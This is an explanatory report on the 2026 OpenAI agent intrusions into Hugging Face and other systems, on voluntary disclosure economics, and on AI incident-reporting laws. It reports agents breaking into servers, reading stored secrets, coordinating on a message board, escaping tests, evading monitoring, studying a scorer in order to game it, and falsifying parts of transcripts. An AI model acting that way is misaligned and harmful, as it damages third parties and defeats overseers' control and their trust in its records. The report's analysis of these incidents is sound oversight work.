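On 5 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked that server out, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. This time they took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

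OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days before the July alarm, but the information had not reached these leaders. The June decision is easier to understand than it looks in retrospect, because ExploitGym is a test of hacking and staff would expect agents in it to behave like hackers. OpenAI admits only that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

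At the Black Hat conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff described the activity that took place in May. The public did not learn what staff had decided in June and July until three weeks later, when the technical report came out and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focused on the missed warnings.

### What the outside investigators agreed to leave out

OpenAI's account of those decisions is the only detailed one, because METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI limited them to events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from the last week of that period.

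The agreement also excluded earlier incidents during training, how OpenAI had investigated, and what it planned to fix. The investigators agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The warning in May fell outside the dates covered, and although the alarms of 27 June and 5 July fell within them, the investigators could not examine how staff responded. They also could not examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, where Axios reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

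Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report hardly touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures". He thought it was still unclear what OpenAI had known and when.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It allowed the investigators to print 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for the work.

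METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Still, an investigator who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften criticism, and the investigators at OpenAI needed that permission. The original plan was a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data.

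Despite these limits, the outside review changed the account of why the models had gone to Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its report that they went to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. METR and Redwood also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. This matters for disclosure in general because developers usually base their accounts of incidents on such records.

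Neither report includes everything the public would need to check the explanation. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents and did not respond when she asked about it.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating a much larger number of incidents, in the tens of thousands (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). In these incidents, advanced models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a test environment, setting up a message board or trying to avoid monitoring. They had happened in recent months, both in internal tests and in the real world, and many were not yet public.

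The number needs several qualifications, most of which Mills gives. It comes from anonymous sources and includes both failed and successful attempts. Some of the tests were deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm. Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, but Anthropic had designed those experiments so that the model could not complete the task without escaping.

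The OECD would probably class most of these events as hazards, so Axios' total is a poor measure of how much damage AI agents have done. OpenAI's count of more than 100 notified organisations is a better measure, though still a rough one. Axios' total does suggest that the companies hold a large collection of near misses that outsiders cannot study. Anthropic usefully publishes rates of misbehaviour in its system cards, but rates from designed experiments cannot replace an account of what happened in ordinary training and testing.

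### The case for waiting

The companies have real reasons not to publish everything at once. OpenAI was searching around 50 petabytes of data for further cases, using about 7,000 dedicated processors and spending more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. OpenAI expected the review to take months. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the work had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

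Early accounts can also be wrong, even when capable people write them in good faith. METR's investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a large project. On their third visit to OpenAI, more than two weeks after they began, they learned that it was an agent's name. If they had published after the first visit, they would have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

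Publication can also harm victims. Services Australia did not confirm the vulnerability in its portal until 15 September and was still strengthening its defences. An announcement on 10 September could have pointed other attackers to an unrepaired system. Naming a victim may also embarrass an organisation that did nothing wrong. Anthropic has not named the three organisations that its models broke into.

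These are good arguments for delaying a public announcement, but much weaker ones for delaying a private warning. A company can tell a victim that its findings are preliminary and correct them later, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face in July. A private warning doesn't reveal the weakness to anyone else, and the victim can help establish the facts. Kwon conceded roughly this in Sydney. The arguments also don't explain the silence about the wiki, whose pages were public anyway. OpenAI may have needed time to work out what its agents had done there, but it could have said it was investigating.

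### Embedded evaluators and silent companies

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since given outsiders a more permanent role. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees now had access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights.

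OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator already inside a company doesn't have to wait for an invitation after something goes wrong, and might have heard about the 27 June alarm within days. The agreed scope would determine whether they could have written about it. If the scope covers only models' behaviour, staff decisions will stay as hidden as they were in August. The companies also chose the evaluators and can presumably end the arrangements.

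Outsiders know much less about developers that have disclosed nothing. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents from a study to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had contributed models and non-public information, according to The Decoder. The results could not cover developers that stayed out of the study.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company had no incidents, had incidents but never looked for them, or found them and kept quiet, as Google did for about two months. Anthropic's answer to the Australian committee was more informative than silence because its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. No one outside the company has confirmed this, but the claim is specific enough for an embedded evaluator to check.

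Outsiders can't be relied on to find the incidents that developers don't disclose. Von Arx and Byrd found the wiki because the agents had written on public pages, often under names that pointed to their developer. Services Australia missed an intrusion into its portal for almost three months. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they have disclosed will therefore make the companies that search hardest look more dangerous than companies that never checked.

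## Why would a developer publish its own errors?

A company that admits a failure usually faces bad press, difficult questions from customers and sometimes lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless published failures in 2026 that no law required them to disclose. Economists have studied such choices since the early 1980s, mostly in relation to share prices, and they started from an argument that hiding bad news shouldn't work.

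### Why silence looks bad

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Applied to AI, it starts with many developers whose safety records are spread evenly from 0 (terrible) to 1 (excellent). Each developer knows its own score and can publish it with proof or stay silent, but cannot lie. Customers value a developer at its true score if it publishes, and at the average score of all the silent developers if it doesn't, because they have no other information about it.

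If nobody publishes, customers value every developer at the average score, 0.5. This undervalues every developer above 0.5, so they publish. The developers that haven't published now average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too. The average of the rest then falls to 0.125, and this repeats until only the worst developer has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

Smith gives a short proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that disclosure cannot stop partway. Suppose customers settle on some value V for a silent developer. Every developer with a score above V publishes, so the silent ones all score between 0 and V, and their average is V/2. If V is above 0, that average is lower than V, so customers will notice that they are overvaluing silent developers.

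One developer's disclosure can push others to disclose, and this may have happened in July 2026. After OpenAI admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face, customers had reason to wonder about every other developer. Nine days later, Anthropic published three incidents of its own and listed how they differed from OpenAI's. A company that thinks its record is better than people assume gains by publishing it, although only Anthropic knows whether it reasoned this way. But Google had similar incidents and said nothing about them until a newspaper asked in September, so disclosure was still far from complete.

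### When publishing is expensive

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure, c. For an AI developer, this might include engineers' time, legal advice and whatever competitors learn from the report. A developer with score x now gets x − c if it publishes.

Let T be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet. Everyone below T keeps quiet, so the silent developers average T/2. For the developer at T, the two options must be worth the same:

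T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

With a cost of 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent. A developer at exactly 0.2 gets the same payoff either way, since publishing gives it 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and silence gives it the silent group's average, which is also 0.1. A developer at 0.15 would get only 0.05 by publishing, so it prefers the 0.1 from staying silent. The cut-off is twice the cost because each developer that drops out has a better record than those already silent, which raises the group's average and makes silence more attractive to the next developer up. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

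### When outsiders can't tell who knows

In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, publishing is free, but some companies have nothing to publish because they don't know their own score. They can't prove that they don't know it, so a company with a bad score can publish nothing and pass for one of them.

Let p be the probability that a developer is uninformed. The silent developers now fall into two groups. The uninformed make up a share p of all developers and have an average score of 0.5. Those that know their score is below T make up a share (1 − p)T and average T/2. Customers value a silent developer at the weighted average of the two groups, and the developer at the cut-off is again indifferent:

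T = [p/2 + (1 − p)T²/2] / [p + (1 − p)T].

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives (1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0, and the positive solution simplifies to

T = √p / (1 + √p).

If half of all developers are uninformed, p is 0.5 and the cut-off is about 0.41, so about 41% of the developers that know their score withhold it. If p falls to 0.1, the cut-off falls to about 0.24. Even when only one developer in a hundred is uninformed, about 9% of the others can still withhold their scores and pass as uninformed.

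Dye's model describes AI developers fairly well, because they often do not know what their agents have done. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest break-in. The model treats p as fixed, but a real developer decides how hard to look, and one that never searches its logs can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents.

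A duty to monitor could therefore bring out more incidents even without a duty to publish them. If monitoring cut p from 0.5 to 0.1, developers with scores between 0.24 and 0.41 would disclose voluntarily, because customers would be less likely to believe that a silent developer simply didn't know. Announcing a search has a similar effect. When OpenAI announced that it was reviewing its old test runs, it made it somewhat harder to claim ignorance later.

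Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat Verrecchia's and Dye's obstacles as two cases of the same obstacle. In their model, each company has a disclosure cost that outsiders cannot see. If every company has the same cost, the result is Verrecchia's model. If each company's cost is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's model, because a company with an infinite cost never publishes, just like a company with no information.

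Bertomeu and colleagues also show that unravelling can occur even when disclosure is costly, contrary to a common belief. If disastrous records are common enough, silence looks so alarming that companies with fairly bad news will accept the cost of disclosing it to show that it is no worse. The Hugging Face intrusion may have had this effect on other developers by giving the public a much more vivid idea of what a silent company might be hiding. The researchers then fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts. They estimated a high average disclosure cost that varied widely between companies. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which older models with a single fixed cost cannot explain.

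Smith suggests another reason why companies publish bad news more often than the classic models predict. In those models, managers care only about their company's current share price. Real managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear being sued for keeping quiet.

### The chance of being found out

In these models, nobody discovers the truth later. AI developers often worry most about later discovery, and a simple rule can take that risk into account.

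Suppose that publishing an incident costs the company D. If the company keeps quiet and someone else reveals the incident, it pays D plus an extra penalty P for having hidden it. If nobody finds out, it pays nothing. With a probability q of exposure, silence costs q(D + P) on average, so the company should publish if

D < q(D + P), or equivalently q > D/(D + P).

With D = 10 and P = 30, exposure costs 40, so the company should publish if q is above 10/40, or 0.25. A fine of 40 for concealment raises the cost of exposure to 80 and halves the threshold to 0.125. The table includes two other changes a government could make.

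| Situation | Cost of publishing | Cost of exposure | Publish if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Fine of 40 for concealment | 10 | 80 | 0.125 |
| Publishing made half as costly | 5 | 35 | 0.14 |
| Fine of 40 for the incident, whoever reveals it | 50 | 80 | 0.625 |

The third row shows how a safe harbour would work by protecting companies that report from some penalties or from having the report used against them. With these numbers, it encourages disclosure almost as much as the fine for concealment does. In the last row, a company expects a fine for the incident itself, so it has more to lose by publishing and will keep the incident secret unless exposure is more likely than not.

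After the Hugging Face incident, Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden business school, warned that companies might hide problems if they feared that reporting them "would automatically trigger punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns". Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* also quotes his colleague Chris Parker, who compares AI incidents to product recalls and wants incentives for companies to come forward and credible consequences for those that don't. The two positions are compatible if companies are penalized for hiding incidents but not for having them.

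The rule fits two of OpenAI's decisions in 2026. By 20 July, Hugging Face already had a clue that pointed to OpenAI, so exposure was close to certain, and OpenAI disclosed the incident the next day. Few people used the German wiki, which may have made discovery seem unlikely. OpenAI confirmed that episode only after Reuters had reported it, so if it was counting on obscurity, it underestimated the chance of discovery, q.

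Two cases that fit are weak evidence when nobody outside the company knows D or P, and Anthropic's case is harder to explain. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the break-ins, and neither had the contractor that ran the tests. The chance of exposure must have looked low, but Anthropic published within a week. This may be partly because it had already told the organisations and the contractor, any of whom could have talked, so publishing was the safer choice. But the risk of exposure cannot explain why Anthropic told them in the first place.

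### Does confessing first soften the blow?

The rule is based on the assumption that being exposed by someone else does more damage than confessing. Psychologists have tested this in experiments on "stealing thunder", their name for revealing one's own bad news before anyone else can.

In *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013), 65 students at a Dutch university read a newspaper article about a fictitious drug company whose cholesterol drug could cause headaches. In one version, the company announced the side effect at its own press conference, while in the other, an outside agency had discovered it. The students could then order a free health-check CD-ROM made by the same company. Of those who read that the company had come forward, 59% ordered it (20 of 34), compared with 13% of the others (4 of 31).

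Fennis and Stroebe suggest two reasons. People expect companies to speak in their own interest, so a company that speaks against it seems honest. When an outsider reveals the problem, people suspect the company was hiding it and infer that it is serious.

A difference of 46 percentage points is very large, but the sample was small and a free CD-ROM is a minor commitment. Larger samples show smaller effects. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) pooled six experiments with 1,573 people. In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician, Brian, whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. They rated his trustworthiness from 1 to 9.

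| How students learned of the donation | Average trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| An oversight committee revealed it | 3.76 |
| Brian revealed it | 4.75 |
| Brian revealed it and explained why he was coming forward | 5.63 |
| Brian revealed it and explained how he had found the problem | 5.73 |

Brian's rating rose by about one point when he confessed and by almost another when he explained himself. Across all six experiments, the correlation between confessing first and trustworthiness was only 0.13, so the source of the news accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the ratings. The effects on his credibility and perceived expertise were even smaller.

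Anthropic told readers how it had found its incidents and what had prompted the search. If the gain that the experiments found from explaining how a problem was discovered carries over to AI, this detail helped Anthropic's reputation as well as informing people. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues point out that a company can give such explanations early, when it may not yet know all the facts of the incident.

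They also cite 2018 research by Krylova and colleagues, who found that a confession earns more credibility when exposure was unlikely. This complicates the decision rule, because D then depends on q. A company that is unlikely to be found out has less reason to confess, but gets more credit if it does. OpenAI could expect little of this credit, because the victim was already investigating the intrusion when OpenAI admitted to it. Anthropic could expect more.

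Researchers disagree about which companies benefit. In two further experiments, Fennis and Stroebe found that coming forward helped only companies with a poor reputation, because people already trusted the others. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, found that companies with a good reputation were trusted more after confessing than companies with a bad one. Both results may be right, because the 2018 comparison is between companies that all confessed, and a well-regarded company could be trusted more without having gained anything by speaking first. The 2018 experiment also found that confessing worked better than being exposed when the crisis concerned a harmful product. An agent that breaks into a server because of a badly configured test is probably closer to a faulty product than to a moral scandal, though the public may not see it that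 way.

The benefit may also depend on people not noticing the tactic. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that confessing first was effective when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Journalists and security researchers read AI companies' announcements with suspicion, so this is a serious limitation.

Most of these experiments compare a confession with an exposure. They give some evidence about P, the extra penalty for being caught, but much less about D, which depends on a comparison with a secret that stays secret. Fennis and Stroebe describe an older study by Baldwin that did include that comparison. Voters liked a politician who revealed his own scandal almost as much as one with no scandal, which would make D very small. But The Conversation's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) describes a loss of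 trust for people who admit to using AI in their jobs. It suggests that the threat of exposure can still make people comply with a disclosure policy, but only if enforcement is strict. Students' reactions to one tidy confession are also a poor guide to how people react to a company whose story changes over several months. The share prices of companies that concealed cyberattacks offer another way to estimate P.

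### Warnings, advertisements and lawyers

A developer may publish its errors so that other people can protect themselves, but competitors also read what it publishes. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders fix the weakness and an accident becomes less likely. But a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

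In Ding's worked example, laboratories with an advanced lead publish 18% of their dangerous findings and the others publish 28%. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If laboratories can also report confidentially to defenders, the rival speeds up after only 8% of the public warnings. Both kinds of laboratory then report almost a third of their findings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. These figures depend on the inputs Ding chose, so only their direction matters. OpenAI's private reports to JFrog are a real example of confidential reporting.

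Ding also proves that, in the model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory gets no outside reward for them. A laboratory that is itself harmed by accidents would not accept the drawbacks of a warning unless the protection outweighed the rival's reaction. This result can fail when rewards are large, because laboratories then publish warnings that provoke rivals more than they help defenders. It can also fail when accidents harm outsiders, because the laboratory doesn't count that harm. In the incidents of 2026, much of the harm fell on companies and agencies that were not involved in the tests.

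Some warnings also advertise the product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders patch their systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing", as Ding recounts. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider later raised the same suspicion about OpenAI, observing that it could tell everyone how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. This motive can only explain disclosures that make a model look impressive. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published failures that would not attract customers, such as a chatbot that flattered its users and a bug that sent requests to the wrong server.

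Customers and staff are another reason to publish errors. Business customers give AI agents access to their own systems and may leave a supplier that hides what its agents do. Employees can also leave, or talk to reporters. Reuters relied on people familiar with OpenAI's affairs to report what the company had known about the wiki. In July 2026, 1,134 AI insiders asked the US government for a way to slow the race, so a fair number of people in the industry are willing to go on record with safety concerns. A company with such employees should assume a higher q than the technical facts of an incident suggest.

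Legal liability can encourage or discourage disclosure. A company that warns a victim promptly may limit the damage it later has to pay for, and fear of lawsuits is one of Smith's reasons for releasing bad news early. But a frank report can also be used as evidence against the company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, warns that companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites signs of this in cyber insurance, where companies that want to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. *How to tell the crisis* describes the same tension between lawyers, who fear the consequences of what a spokesperson says, and crisis managers, who want quick and full disclosure. OpenAI denies an allegation of this kind, that its lawyers discouraged staff from investigating further.

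Finally, people at these companies may think it is right to tell the truth about a dangerous technology. This is hard to show from public statements, because a company that cares only about its reputation would publish many of the same ones. Actions that go against a company's interests and that few people are likely to see are better evidence. Anthropic's messages to organisations that had noticed nothing are an example, although it may also have had legal reasons for sending them. OpenAI waited 29 days before emailing the Australian government, which is evidence against this motive.

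### Getting ahead of regulation

A company may also hope that voluntary action will make a law seem unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) analyzes when this succeeds, and its key assumption is that the public has to spend time and money to get a law passed.

In a simplified example, a law would be worth 100 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 30. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 70. If companies voluntarily provide 75 of the 100, the law would add only 25, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns. The companies avoid the last and perhaps most expensive quarter of what the law would have required. The public gets 75 instead of 70, so pre-empting the law doesn't necessarily harm the public.

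Maxwell and colleagues found support for the theory in data on toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by membership in conservation groups, and found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat increased.

Unlike a voluntary cut in pollution, which weakens the case for a law, publishing an incident gives lawmakers a reason to regulate. Two days after OpenAI's July disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident as a reason. The bill would require developers to be able to shut down certain powerful systems. Disclosure alone is therefore a poor way to hold off regulation. The theory that companies act voluntarily to hold it off fits better with what they announce alongside a disclosure, such as new safeguards, outside evaluators and OpenAI's promise to write its own disclosure framework.

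### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's law on the most capable AI models. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, no other major AI laboratory had asked for changes to the law before, and the Hugging Face intrusion had not triggered the law's reporting rules.

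OpenAI had resisted this kind of law for two years. It opposed a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked the governor to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The next day it publicly warned of a "patchwork of state rules" (OpenAI, 2025). It supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

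The 2025 letter is close to a textbook case of pre-emption, with OpenAI offering its existing voluntary commitments as a substitute for a new state law. The 2026 request doesn't fit the theory in its simple form, since a company trying to prevent regulation would be unlikely to ask for more of it.

The charitable explanation is that OpenAI had learned from its own models that an AI system can do damage before its release, which the law had not been written to address. OpenAI was also already adopting better safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It therefore had a legitimate interest in its competitors doing the same, since otherwise careful companies fall behind. A Google DeepMind employee who doubted that companies would slow down by themselves asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" Nathan Calvin of Encode AI mocked OpenAI's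 account of its past support for SB 53 but still welcomed the request, because he thought it useful for policymakers to hear from OpenAI itself that an unreleased model can be dangerous.

One strategic explanation is that the new duties could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, made this argument to Fortune, though he conceded that the safeguards might also be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But SB 53's main duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups would be affected only if California extended the law to them. In 2025, Lehane had asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could bear more easily. For now, any advantage would be over other large companies that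 monitor less.

OpenAI may also have wanted to shape a law that it expected anyway. The Next Web notes that Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of agent hacks 18 days earlier. By proposing its own definition, OpenAI could steer legislators towards a narrow one. Its wording would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which was already widely known. It probably would not have covered the takeover of the German wiki, whose pages were public. Some OpenAI officials may already have known about that takeover. But the wording probably would have covered the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI had not yet disclosed, although its security team had documented it at least nine days before the request. This weakens the idea that OpenAI drafted the wording purely to protect itself. The charitable explanation is also weakened, because OpenAI waited another 20 days to tell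 the Australian agency.

OpenAI may have risked little by making the request, because California's legislative session was in its final days and it was unclear whether an amendment could pass in time. Critics had previously accused the company of writing rules to suit itself. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw its California ballot initiative on children's safety, arguing that the initiative was too narrow and would limit families' ability to sue.

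OpenAI's conduct since then does not settle the matter. Five days after the request, it announced that it now monitored its more capable models during training and testing. That suggests it believed in the practice, but it also means the law would have been less of a burden for OpenAI than for competitors that had not started monitoring.

OpenAI's lobbying would be better evidence of its motives. If the charitable explanation is right, OpenAI will probably spend money and political effort on the amendment in a new session, when it has a real chance of passing, and ask the trade groups that oppose such laws to change their position. The California Assembly's record of SB 53 lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents in 2025. OpenAI will probably also accept changes that would hurt it in particular, such as a definition broad enough to include the wiki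 or a fine for late notice to victims. If the strategic explanation is right, it will probably resist those changes and support ones that mainly burden others.

OpenAI's position on federal law may be the most revealing. Lehane says he wants a national law with mandatory safety standards. If OpenAI backs a federal law that is weaker than California's and overrides it, the 2026 request will look like a temporary departure from what the company asked for in 2025.

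## What must developers report by law?

SB 53, the California law that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen, has applied to frontier developers since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the EU requires reports under two articles of its AI Act, and Congress is considering several bills. The rules differ in their deadlines and penalties, but they differ most in how much harm an AI system has to do before its developer must report anything.

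### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, meaning any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Operations used for later fine-tuning count too, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The reporting duty applies regardless of revenue, though several of the law's other duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, however capable those models are.

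The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

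"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

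If hackers copy the weights of a company's best model and sell them, the first category applies only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If an agent escapes its developer's control and does $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, the incident probably falls outside the second and third categories as well.

Only the fourth category can clearly apply before any harm occurs, and it depends on the developer's judgement. The law gives no measure of a "materially increased" risk, so two engineers could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether the company has to report them. The engineers making this judgement also work for the company that would have to file the report.

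### How the definition became so narrow

Earlier versions of the bill were broader. Legislators changed it in response to opponents, and a state assembly committee reviewed the changes on 11 September 2025, 18 days before the governor signed the bill. According to the committee's analysis, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), one change limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The analysis does not name the categories, but the first and third are the ones that now require death or bodily injury.

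Legislators also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They had planned to make developers publish risk assessments of models used inside the company, but developers now send only confidential summaries to the state. The committee warned that the latest amendments were so recent that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the bill.

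A narrow definition has a reasonable justification, because an emergency-management agency has limited capacity to assess thousands of odd behaviours by AI models, and companies would spend time reporting trivial ones. But in its findings at the start of the law, the legislature describes timely reports as essential to informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". With the main exception of the fourth category, the duty starts only when somebody gets hurt, so it is badly suited to revealing emerging risks.

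### What California receives, and what it may publish

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES, the governor's emergency office. The committee's analysis describes the 15 days as starting from the incident itself. The two dates can be far apart, as when Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest break-in of 2026. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

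The reporting section, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, asks for four pieces of information:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved internal use of a model

The last item shows that the law can cover incidents inside a company as well as those involving released products. The form is brief, though, and OpenAI's five-paragraph email to Services Australia would probably have contained enough information to complete it. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, so Cal OES could receive only a short, early account of an incident.

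The section does not require the developer to tell the victim. Even if the Medicare intrusion had met California's definition, OpenAI could have complied by reporting it to Cal OES within 15 days, without contacting Services Australia.

Members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. That choice may matter, because outsiders found the German wiki, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems.

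Reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. Cal OES and the state attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymized and aggregated. If only two or three companies have filed reports, the agency may have to be very vague to avoid identifying them.

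Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the state to a danger before it causes an incident, but they are confidential too.

### New York and Illinois

By October 2026, all three states had enacted incident reporting requirements for frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a Washington think tank. New York's law is the RAISE Act, and Illinois's is SB 315. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before a federal draft appeared in June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

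New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it adds little to the range of events that developers must report, but it requires them to report sooner. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives New York's deadline as 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that has to report the same incident in both states will probably work to New York's deadline.

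### Two duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models and another for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

The first duty, in Article 55, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of California's threshold, so the EU covers some models that SB 53 leaves out. The second duty is in Article 73.

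Both duties concern serious incidents. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

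| | California, SB 53 | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
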